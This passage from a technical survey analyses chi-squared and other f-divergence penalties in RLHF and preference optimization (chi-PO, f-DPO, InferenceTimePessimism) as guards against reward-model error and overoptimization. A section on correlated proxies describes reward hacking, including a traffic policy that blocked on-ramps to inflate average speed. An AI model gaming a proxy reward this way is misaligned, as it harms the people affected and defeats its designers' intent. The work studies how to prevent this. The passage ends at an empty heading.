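$$r(y) = \beta f'\big(t(y)\big) + \lambda - \alpha(y) .$$

The term $\lambda$ is the same for every response, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. The multiplier $\alpha(y)$ can differ between responses and does not cancel, but by complementary slackness it can be positive only for responses with zero probability. If the optimal policy gives every response positive probability, every $\alpha(y)$ is zero and the reward is $\beta f'(t)$ plus a constant.

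Wang and colleagues ensure this by requiring an invertible link function that is undefined at zero. What matters is the Inada condition described earlier, that the link falls to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero. The Cressie–Read penalties between the two directions of KL meet it too. For a preferred response with ratio $t_w$ and a rejected one with ratio $t_l$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

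It takes the same four probabilities to compute as DPO's loss, those of two responses under two models. The link determines how much a change in either response counts:

| Penalty | Link at a ratio of 10 | Link at a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| Forward KL | 0.9 | −9.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.6 | −1.7 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 11.3 | −3.2 |

Under forward KL, starting from the reference model's probabilities, making the preferred response likelier adds at most $\beta$ to the implied reward difference, while making the rejected response ten times rarer adds $9\beta$. Once the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's have moved away from one, training with this link lowers the loss mainly by suppressing rejected responses. The mixed chi-squared link instead emphasizes making preferred responses likelier.

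Pure chi-squared fails the test because its link never goes below $-1$. In the earlier three-response example with $\beta = 1$ and a top reward of 100, the most common response had a reward of 0 and lost all its probability, and the break-even reward was 1.9. Applying the identity to that policy gives the common response an implied reward of $1.9 - 1 = 0.9$, as it would if the true reward were $-50$. The middle response, whose true reward is 1, would then seem to beat the common one 52 percent of the time instead of 73. Total variation fails because its link takes only two values and so has no inverse.

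*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) confirms that the step from reward to policy still works for chi-squared. Only DPO's shortcut of skipping the separate reward model needs the stricter condition, so engineers who fit one can use the pure chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues also analyze that version.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also points out a drawback of this condition. If the link falls to minus infinity, training can bring the loss on a comparison to zero by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever the reference policy was. This applies to pairs whose labels all agree. If 80 of 100 labelers prefer one response, the loss is lowest at an implied reward difference of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and suppressing the other response any further raises the loss. With a single label per pair, there is no opposing label to limit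 the suppression, so the policy stays near the reference only if training stops early or other comparisons pull it back.

### χPO

Huang and colleagues make the identity work by adding reverse KL to the chi-squared divergence. Up to a constant that cancels, the link of the sum is $\phi(z) = z + \log z$. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and $R$. χPO then chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\sum \log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(t_w) - \beta\phi(t_l)\big]\Big),$$

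where the sum runs over the recorded comparisons and the clip moves any value outside the interval from $-2R$ to $2R$ to the nearer end. Apart from the clip, the algorithm differs from DPO in one line of code.

A short calculation shows what each part of the link contributes. At the optimum, $t - 1 + \log t = (r-\lambda)/\beta$, where $\lambda$ is the break-even reward, and the right-hand side lies between $-R/\beta$ and $R/\beta$. If $t$ is above one, $\log t$ is positive, so $t$ is at most $1 + R/\beta$. If $t$ is below one, $t-1$ is negative, so $\log t$ is at least $-R/\beta$. Together,

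$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; t \;\le\; 1 + \frac{R}{\beta} .$$

The chi-squared term sets the ceiling, which would be $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL alone, while the KL term sets a floor above zero, which is all the identity requires. Huang and colleagues show that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover well, and that this guarantee is the same for any positive KL weight up to one.

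The clip does not exclude the optimal policy, because true rewards never differ by more than $R$. It also partly answers the objection about vanishing responses, since a comparison stops affecting the gradient once the implied reward difference exceeds $2R$. But the limit is loose for rejected responses. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, if the preferred response keeps its reference probability, the clip takes effect only when the rejected one is about 180 million times less likely than under the reference policy. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, the clip takes effect when the preferred one is 18 times as likely as under the reference policy. Under DPO, the same implied difference would require the preferred response to be 485 million times as likely.

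### Approaching a fixed target

In f-DPO and χPO, the divergence is a penalty for leaving the reference policy, so changing the divergence changes the optimal policy. Other methods with similar names use a divergence to measure how far the policy is from a target chosen beforehand. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, f-DPG. Its target $p$ can be any distribution that can be evaluated. It might be the original model's distribution with all texts that contain a curse word removed, a distribution whose texts mention women and men equally often, or the KL-optimal policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$.

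To move the policy toward the target, f-DPG uses ordinary reinforcement learning with a pseudo-reward in place of the reward. Each text $x$ that the policy $\pi$ produces earns

$$-f'\big(u(x)\big), \qquad u(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)} .$$

Go and colleagues prove that following the policy gradient for this pseudo-reward is the same as gradient descent on the divergence of $\pi$ from $p$. The pseudo-reward is higher for texts that the policy produces less often than the target does. Under forward KL it is $p/\pi$, which can be very large, while under total variation it is always plus or minus one half. A text with a curse word has zero probability under the first target above, so its pseudo-reward is minus infinity under reverse KL but only $-\log 2$ under Jensen–Shannon.

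When the target is fixed in advance, the choice of divergence affects how training proceeds and, if the model cannot match the target, which compromise it reaches. Neither effect reliably protects against errors in the reward. In the three-response example with a reward of 5 for the rare response, the KL-optimal target gives that response 56.5 percent of the probability, and f-DPG trains the model toward that figure whichever divergence measures the distance. Under a chi-squared penalty on departure from the reference, the optimal policy would give it 5.9 percent. An engineer who uses f-DPG and distrusts the reward has to change the target, for example to this chi-squared-optimal policy.

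Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, apply target matching to comparisons. Let $q = \sigma(\beta\log t_w - \beta\log t_l)$ be the probability with which the policy's implied rewards favor the preferred response. The label would demand $q = 1$, which they soften to $1-\epsilon$, and the loss is

$$(1-\epsilon)\, f\!\left(\frac{q}{1-\epsilon}\right) + \epsilon\, f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{\epsilon}\right).$$

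This loss becomes DPO's when the generator is $-\log u$ and $\epsilon$ approaches zero. With $u\log u$ it becomes the loss of EXO, another preference-optimization method. (Han and colleagues call these generators reverse and forward KL, the opposite of the usage here.) The loss is a divergence between two distributions over two outcomes, so its minimum is at $q = 1-\epsilon$ for every strictly convex generator. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the logarithms of the two density ratios differ by 46 at the minimum. The smoothing constant sets this difference, and the generator determines only how strongly the loss penalizes deviations from it. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) describes another family of losses, BPO, which also leaves DPO's optimal policy unchanged, and contrasts it with f-DPO on this point.

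### Limiting each update

Divergences have a third role in reinforcement learning. The policy generates a batch of responses, and engineers usually take several gradient steps on that batch. Each step moves the policy further from the version that generated the responses, which makes the batch a less reliable guide. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm, clips this ratio. Once $\rho$ leaves an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that the reward favors, the token stops contributing to the gradient.

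Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization*, replace this cutoff with a limit on the variance of $\rho$. They justify it by expanding an f-divergence around a ratio of one. The constant term is zero because $f(1)=0$, and the linear term averages to zero because the ratios average to one, which leaves

$$D_f \approx \frac{f''(1)}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho) .$$

For small updates, smooth divergences therefore differ only by a scale factor. R²VPO maximizes the average of $\rho A$, where the advantage $A$ measures how much better than expected a token turned out, subject to a limit on the average of $(\rho-1)^2$. Training adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$ on this limit, and the gradient uses $A - 2\lambda(\rho-1)$ in place of $A$. A token with a large advantage can thus still influence the policy at a ratio where PPO's clipping would remove its gradient. R²VPO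 outperformed strong clipping-based methods in six of seven language-model settings on mathematics benchmarks.

However, ratios are a questionable measure of change for individual tokens. A language model chooses among many tokens, most of them very improbable. An earlier version of the same work, *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), reports that $\rho$ stays close to one for tokens to which the old policy gave a probability near one, and varies widely for improbable tokens. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 100 for the first token, though hardly any probability has moved, and 0.81 for the second, which is inside PPO's usual interval even though almost a fifth of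 the probability has moved to other tokens. A chi-squared penalty divides each squared change by the old probability, so before any common factor the penalty is 0.098 for the rare token and 0.036 for the common one.

Yao and colleagues multiply the penalty by the old probability, which cancels that weighting. Their method, DRPO, uses

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\delta}\,\mu\,(\rho-1)^2$$

for each token, where $\mu$ is the token's old probability. The maximum is at an absolute change in probability of $\delta$, whatever the token's rarity and however large its advantage. If an update carries the policy past that point, the gradient changes sign and pulls it back. With $\delta = 0.2$, the rare token above keeps 99.5 percent of its influence if its advantage is positive. Under a ratio-based penalty with its optimum at 1.2, its gradient would have the opposite sign and be 494 times as large.

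This is compatible with χPO's use of chi-squared to penalize rare responses heavily, because the two penalties guard against different errors. A reward model is least reliable on responses that the reference policy seldom produces, so χPO has to keep the policy away from them. In a reinforcement learning update, however, the policy has just produced the rare token and received a score for the response, so a heavy penalty on that token mostly discourages exploration.

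Limiting the size of each update does little to protect against a wrong reward, because each update is measured against the latest version of the policy and small changes accumulate. If each of 100 successive updates raises a response's probability by a factor of 1.2, the total factor is about 83 million. An update limit makes this drift slower and steadier, which gives engineers a chance to notice it, but only a penalty on distance from the reference can stop it.

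### Ratios of whole responses

The theory of f-DPO and χPO concerns whole responses, and the density ratio of a response is the product of its token ratios. If each of 300 tokens becomes 5 percent more likely, the response becomes about 2.3 million times as likely. DPO uses only the logarithm of this ratio, 14.6, but χPO also uses the ratio itself. That ratio can overflow in the half-precision format that many training programs use, which cannot represent numbers above 65,504.

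The choice of link also affects the gradient. When the logarithm of a ratio $t$ changes, DPO's link changes by the same amount, while χPO's changes by $t+1$ times that amount. Suppose a large training step raises a rejected response's ratio into the millions. Without the clip, the next correction could be millions of times larger than in DPO. The clip prevents any correction, because the comparison lies beyond $-2R$, where the gradient is zero. All ratios start at one, well inside the limits, but training needs small steps to keep them there.

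The bound on the ratio is also strict for long texts. If the reward range is ten times $\beta$, the optimal χPO policy can make a particular response at most 11 times likelier. Over 300 tokens, that is an average increase of 0.8 percent in probability per token. The policy can still change noticeably, because thousands of similar responses can all become 11 times likelier.

Engineers often apply a penalty to each token instead of to the whole response. For reverse KL this makes no difference in principle, because the expected token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. Chi-squared penalties do not add up this way, because each equals $(C-1)/2$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient (the expected density ratio under the policy), and coverage coefficients multiply across tokens. If $C$ is 1.01 for every token, the token penalties sum to 1.5 over 300 tokens, while the penalty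 for the whole response is 9.4. Over 1,000 tokens, the figures are 5 and about 10,500. A token-level chi-squared penalty is therefore much weaker than a response-level one on long responses, and the bound of $1 + R/\beta$ no longer applies to the whole response.

Reinforcement learning has a further difficulty because it must estimate the divergence from samples. The definition averages $f(t)$ over responses from the reference policy, so an estimate that uses responses from the tuned policy must average $f(t)/t$ instead. With the simplest generators, a response that has become 100 times rarer contributes $\log t = -4.6$ under reverse KL and $-(\log t)/t = 460$ under forward KL. When Wang and colleagues subtracted forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties from the reward in PPO, training became unstable, which they attribute to the much wider range of these penalties. Moving the penalty from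 the reward to a separate loss term gave better results.

Chi-squared estimates can be far too low when the policy gives a response much more probability than the reference does. Suppose the policy assigns 1 percent of its probability to a response that the reference produces once in a million attempts. That response adds 50 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.09 nats to reverse KL. A batch of 50 responses sampled from the policy misses it 60 percent of the time, and the estimate then omits almost the entire divergence. f-DPO and χPO avoid this problem because they need density ratios only for the responses being compared.

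Another approach adjusts for length. DPO-type losses depend only on the difference between two responses, so they can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) adds a term that maintains the total length-normalized probability of the preferred and rejected responses. The term reduced unwanted changes within preferred responses, including at outlier tokens, and improved the trade-off between generation quality and general ability. Normalizing by length keeps the numbers manageable, but a length-normalized ratio is no longer the density ratio in the theory, so bounds like χPO's do not apply to it.

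### Chi-squared regularization at sampling time

One can also apply the penalty without training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, leave the reference policy unchanged and choose among its responses with a procedure called InferenceTimePessimism. The procedure uses the pure chi-squared penalty because it doesn't need to recover a reward from the policy, and it never computes a product of token ratios.

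The optimal density ratio under chi-squared is $\max(r - c,\,0)/\beta$, where the cutoff reward $c$ lies $\beta$ below break-even. The procedure draws $N$ responses, scores them with the reward model, and finds the $c$ at which these ratios average to one. Sorting the scores makes this quick. It then goes through sampled responses one at a time and accepts each with probability proportional to its ratio, scaled so that a response with the maximum possible reward is always accepted. It returns the first accepted response, or one final draw if it accepts none.

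Suppose ten responses have scores of 0.2 (five of them), 0.6 (four) and 1.0 (one), with a maximum reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.2$. The cutoff is then 0.28, and the ratios are 0, 1.6 and 3.6. The procedure rejects the lowest group, accepts a middle response with probability 0.44, and always accepts the top one. If the ten are representative of the reference policy, the procedure returns the top response 36 percent of the time. Best-of-10 would always return it, so an inflated score on that response would do much more damage than under this procedure.

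Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study soft best-of-n sampling, the KL counterpart. It picks one of the $N$ responses with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In the example, it returns the top response 61 percent of the time. They find that this smoothing also reduces overoptimization compared with ordinary best-of-n, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

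Chi-squared also requires less computation. The number of draws needed for rejection sampling grows with the largest density ratio. With chi-squared, that number is roughly the maximum reward divided by $\beta$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas with KL it can be exponential in the same quantity. If the maximum reward is ten times $\beta$, chi-squared needs tens of draws, while KL can need tens of thousands.

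For the guarantee, let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on responses from the reference policy, and let $C$ be the coverage coefficient of whatever policy one would like to match. Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \beta\, C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta} .$$

With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, all three terms equal $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. There are cases in which every method falls short by at least a quarter of that amount. The performance guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples $N$ grows. In best-of-n sampling, a larger $N$ makes both a good response and a badly overrated one more likely to appear. Its worst-case shortfall grows with $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, and even with the best $N$ it can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, which is larger than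 $\varepsilon$ when the error is small. If the density ratio of the policy to be matched is bounded for every response and not just on average, a well-chosen $N$ nearly closes this gap.

Choosing the best $\beta$ requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which users generally do not know. Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ and compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table gives each method's percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini alone, with InferenceTimePessimism listed first.

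| Reward model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (advanced problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism has the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than the model without any selection. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but kept $N$ at 8,192, and best-of-n might have done better with a smaller $N$. They suspect that the tasks also narrow the gap. When answers are either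 right or wrong, the best policy spreads its probability over all correct responses in proportion to the reference, so its density ratio is the same for each of them. Under their theory, best-of-n should do well in this case.

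## Why the chi-squared divergence limits reward-model error

The guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism contains the term $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on reference responses and $C$ is a coverage coefficient. The same term appears in most theoretical arguments for chi-squared penalties. It comes from an inequality that limits how much a reward model's average error can grow when the policy changes.

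### How the error grows

Let $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r(y)$ be the error of the reward model $\hat r$ on response $y$, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square value under the reference policy. Under a new policy $\pi$ with density ratios $t(y)$, the average error is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,t(y)\,e(y) \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,t(y)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e(y)^2}\,,$$

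where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last factor is $\varepsilon$. The sum in the factor before it is the coverage coefficient $C$, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,t^2 = \pi\,t$. As noted earlier, $C = 1 + 2\chi^2$, so

$$\text{average error under } \pi \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1 + 2\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})} = \varepsilon\sqrt{C}\,.$$

Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove this bound for RLHF in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Their chi-squared divergence is twice the one used here, so their formula has no factor of 2.

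The bound can be nearly exact. In the three-response example, suppose the reward model rates the rare response at 5 when its true value is 0, and rates the others correctly. The root-mean-square error is then 0.5. At $\beta = 1$, the reverse KL policy has $C = 32.1$, so its average error can be at most 2.83, and the actual error is 2.82. The chi-squared policy has $C = 1.32$, which limits its average error to 0.57, and the actual error is 0.29. The bound is exact when the error is proportional to the density ratio, and optimization pushes toward that case because overrated responses gain the most probability.

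Adding a constant to every reward does not change the resulting policy, so only the increase in average error relative to the reference matters. The same argument, with $t-1$ in place of $t$, shows that this increase is at most $\sqrt{2\chi^2}$ times the standard deviation of the error.

Prompts can shift as well as responses. Tang and colleagues show that the factor $\sqrt{C}$ is at most a prompt factor times a response factor. If one kind of prompt makes up 1 percent of the labeled data and 10 percent of actual use, the prompt factor is 1.35, and no penalty on responses can reduce it.

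### Why KL gives no such bound

Suppose a reward model is exact except on a group of responses that it overrates by 1, and the reference policy produces one of these once in 10,000 attempts. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.01. Under a policy that produces them half the time, the average error is 0.5. That policy has a reverse KL divergence of 3.9 from the reference policy and a chi-squared divergence of about 1,250.

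Now suppose the reference produces the group only once in 100 million attempts. The root-mean-square error is a hundred times smaller, but a policy that gives the group half its probability still has an average error of 0.5. Its KL divergence is only 8.5, while its chi-squared divergence is 12.5 million. A modest KL budget can therefore permit large errors from a reward model that looks almost perfect on reference responses.

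KL does have an inequality of its own. Since $\beta\log Z$ is the best value that fine-tuning can reach, treating the error itself as the reward gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) \;\le\; \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{e(y)/\beta}\,.$$

The last term depends on the average exponential of the error, which a few large errors can dominate even when the mean square is tiny. The same difference appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected loss of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution fitted to data. The usual bounds use KL. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives a version with the chi-squared divergence that requires only finite variance, but this bound is much looser at high confidence levels.

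### χPO's guarantee

Huang and colleagues build their theorem for χPO on the chi-squared inequality. Suppose there are $n$ comparisons, true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and training chooses from a set $\Pi$ of policies whose implied rewards for two responses never differ by more than $V$. The quantity

$$\varepsilon_n = V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

then takes the place of the root-mean-square error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, χPO's shortfall in true reward against any policy with coverage coefficient $C$ is at most a constant times the same sum of three terms as for InferenceTimePessimism:

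$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_n + \beta\,C + \frac{\varepsilon_n^2}{\beta}\,.$$

The bound holds for all comparison policies at once, including the reference policy. Since $C = 1$ for the reference, χPO should never end up much worse than it. For methods without a suitable penalty, the guarantees depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in $\Pi$, which can be very large.

The second term is bias. The penalty makes a well-covered policy look worse than it is, by an amount proportional to $\beta C$, even if it is better than the reference. The third term is overoptimization. χPO's policy is exactly optimal for its implied reward under the mixed penalty, so it will exploit errors in that reward whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. With $x = \sqrt{1+2\chi^2}$, errors can add at most $\varepsilon_n x$ to the policy's apparent value, while the chi-squared penalty subtracts $\beta(x^2-1)/2$.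 The penalty grows with the square of $x$, so the net gain from exploitation can't exceed $\varepsilon_n^2/(2\beta) + \beta/2$ however far the policy moves from the reference.

The KL penalty grows too slowly for this argument to work. If errors are at most 1, a KL penalty outweighs the gain from exploiting them only when $\beta$ is around $1/\log(1/\varepsilon_n^2)$ or more, and this threshold hardly falls as data accumulate. A chi-squared penalty needs only a $\beta$ of order $\varepsilon_n$. With $\beta = \varepsilon_n/\sqrt{C}$, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $C$.

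### Four responses and two rewards

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. Half the time, the reference model produces a safe response, $a_0$, which has a reward of ½. Two rare responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each have probability $1/(2n)$. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but it is unknown which. The remaining response, $a_3$, has a reward of 0.

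The $n$ comparisons contain $2n$ sampled responses, and for large $n$ there is about a 13 percent chance that neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ is among them. In that case, both candidate rewards fit the data equally well. Suppose $a_1$ is the good response but the fitted reward favors $a_2$. We can't expect any method to find $a_1$, because its coverage coefficient is $2n$. However, $a_0$ has a coefficient of 2, so a good method should achieve a reward of nearly ½.

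DPO's optimal policy gives $a_2$ odds of $e^{1/(2\beta)}/n$ against $a_0$. If $\beta$ is below $1/(2\log n)$, the worthless response $a_2$ is more likely than $a_0$. For $n = 100$, this threshold is 0.109, and the table gives the shortfall relative to always choosing $a_0$.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.498 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.107 |
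| 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.186 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives $a_2$ 60 percent of the probability and χPO gives it 2.9 percent. DPO also lowers the probability of both responses in the data, $a_0$ from 50 to 40 percent and $a_3$ from 49 to 0.3 percent, while χPO raises $a_0$ to 93 percent. Engineers often see DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses in practice.

At the two larger weights, χPO does worse than DPO because its stronger penalty causes more bias. With the best weight for each, the shortfall is 0.082 for DPO and 0.022 for χPO. With $\beta$ near $1/\log n$, DPO's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the rate that χPO's theorem guarantees, so this example alone does not show that DPO fails at every weight.

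Adding one prompt is enough to show how the failure arises, although Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to cover every $\beta$. Suppose the second prompt has two equally common responses whose rewards differ slightly, and the reward model rates both correctly. A large $\beta$ now hurts because it makes the policy often choose the worse response. With $n$ = 1,000,000 and a reward difference of 0.046, DPO loses at least 0.010 on the second prompt if $\beta$ is above 0.036, and at least a quarter on the first if $\beta$ is smaller. χPO with $\beta = 0.001$ loses about 0.0001 on the first prompt and almost nothing on the second. If the reward difference is chosen to suit $n$, DPO's loss at its best $\beta$ shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, which is exponentially slower than $1/\sqrt n$.

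### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the exact optimal policy under the mixed penalty (realizability). Its error bound also includes the logarithm of the number of policies in $\Pi$. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, that logarithm is about 11 billion, so with a few hundred thousand comparisons the bound exceeds any possible reward. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error scales with coverage and data, but it does not predict the error of an actual language model.

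The limit $V$ on implied rewards is less restrictive for χPO than for DPO, because the clip in χPO's loss controls these rewards without excluding the optimal policy. For DPO, any set of policies that contains the optimal one may have to include density ratios as large as $e^{R/\beta}$.

The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is much better than another, labelers nearly always choose it, so more labels add little information about how much better it is. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with $e^{4R}$, which is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and about 490 million for a range of 5. Earlier analyses of preference learning contain the same kind of exponential factor.

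Engineers who do not know the coverage coefficient $C$ can set $\beta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon_n$, but the leading term then becomes $C\,\varepsilon_n$ instead of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_n$. This makes it ten times larger when $C = 100$. If $\Pi$ comes from a set of bounded reward functions, a single value of $\beta$ gives the better rate against every comparison policy. However, that value depends on the true reward, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find it from data.

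The Bradley–Terry model also excludes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With cycles there may be no best response, so a common goal is instead the minimax winner, the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of this winner is not enough to learn it. They construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences, and in each the reference covers a minimax winner with density ratios of at most 2. Every algorithm has an expected error of at least ⅛ on one of them, however many comparisons it gets. This is because whether a policy is a minimax winner depends on how it fares against its rivals, and the data may not include them. An iterative version of χPO, in which the policy plays against itself, has a guarantee when every policy has a nearly best rival that the reference covers well.

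One can also object to root-mean-square error as the measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that doubling every proxy reward changes this error but not the response that best-of-n sampling selects. Developers also usually judge a model by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which people or a strong model prefer its response. When the reward model's error is measured in pairwise win rates, best-of-n is optimal, although it still needs regularization to stop its performance from declining as $n$ grows.

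### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Correlation does not depend on the proxy's scale, so *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a proxy that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. A policy trained to maximize average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

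Let $\tilde G$ and $G$ be a policy's gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. One can write the standardized proxy as $\rho$ times the standardized true reward, plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, a new policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most $\sqrt{2\chi^2}$. This gives Laidlaw and colleagues' bound:

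$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{2\chi^2}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximizes it can't be reward hacking, though it may not be an improvement either. The higher the correlation, the weaker the penalty has to be.

The chi-squared divergence here compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. For a chatbot that gives a single response, this is equivalent to comparing action probabilities, but the two differ in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to give a bound of this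 kind. Occupancy measures are harder to work with, and the researchers' algorithm trains a separate network to estimate the density ratios.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best against the worst true reward with the given correlation. This amounts to splitting the true reward into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it, and the result is

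$$G \;\ge\; \rho\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{2\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}\,.$$

This bound is the exact worst case, so it is never weaker than the earlier one. With $\rho = 0.8$, $\tilde G = 1$ and $\sqrt{2\chi^2} = 1.2$, it guarantees a gain of 0.40 instead of 0.35. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\rho$, which grows without limit as the correlation approaches zero, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' weight never exceeds 1. The worst-case reward is a linear function of the density ratio and the proxy, and for a given proxy score it is lowest where the policy has increased its visits most. Engineers still have to assume a value for $\rho$. In situations that the base policy never visits, the correlation does not constrain the reward, so the worst-case reward has no lower limit.

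For a single prompt under the ordinary chi-squared penalty, $t-1$ is proportional to the proxy reward minus its average as long as every response keeps some probability. Then $2\chi^2 = \tilde G^2$, so the bound's second term vanishes and the true gain is exactly $\rho\,\tilde G$. In ordinary units, this is the covariance of proxy and true reward under the reference, divided by $\beta$. If the correlation is positive, lowering $\beta$ keeps improving true quality until some response's probability reaches zero.

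In the three-response example, suppose again that the rare response is rated 5 but worth 0, which leaves a correlation of 0.48. The reference earns a true reward of 0.09. Under chi-squared, the true reward rises to 0.64 as $\beta$ falls to 0.14, the point at which the policy stops giving the common response. It then declines, falling below the reference's once $\beta$ is under 0.044. Under reverse KL, the true reward peaks at 0.13, when $\beta$ is near 1.6, and is below the reference's at any $\beta$ under 0.98. The example suits chi-squared, since the only error is a large overrating of a rare response.

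*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that every convex penalty already protects against an adversary, whereas Liu and colleagues choose theirs explicitly. A policy's penalized value equals its expected reward after an adversary has subtracted the most harmful change $\Delta(y)$ from a permitted set. Under reverse KL, the set contains all changes for which $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ averages at most 1 under the reference. Under chi-squared, it contains those for which $\mathbb{E}[\Delta] + \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)/(2\beta) \le 0$ under the reference, provided the changes are small enough that no response would reach zero probability. The worst change is $\beta f'(t)$, plus a constant shared by all responses, where $t$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Relative to a response whose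 probability has not changed, one that has become ten times likelier is protected against being overrated by $2.3\beta$ under KL and $9\beta$ under chi-squared. At the optimal policy, the worst change leaves every response in use with the same reward, so shifting probability between them would not raise the expected reward. The protection covers only errors in the permitted set, which depends on the penalty and not on the mistakes the reward model actually makes.

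### Fast rates for KL

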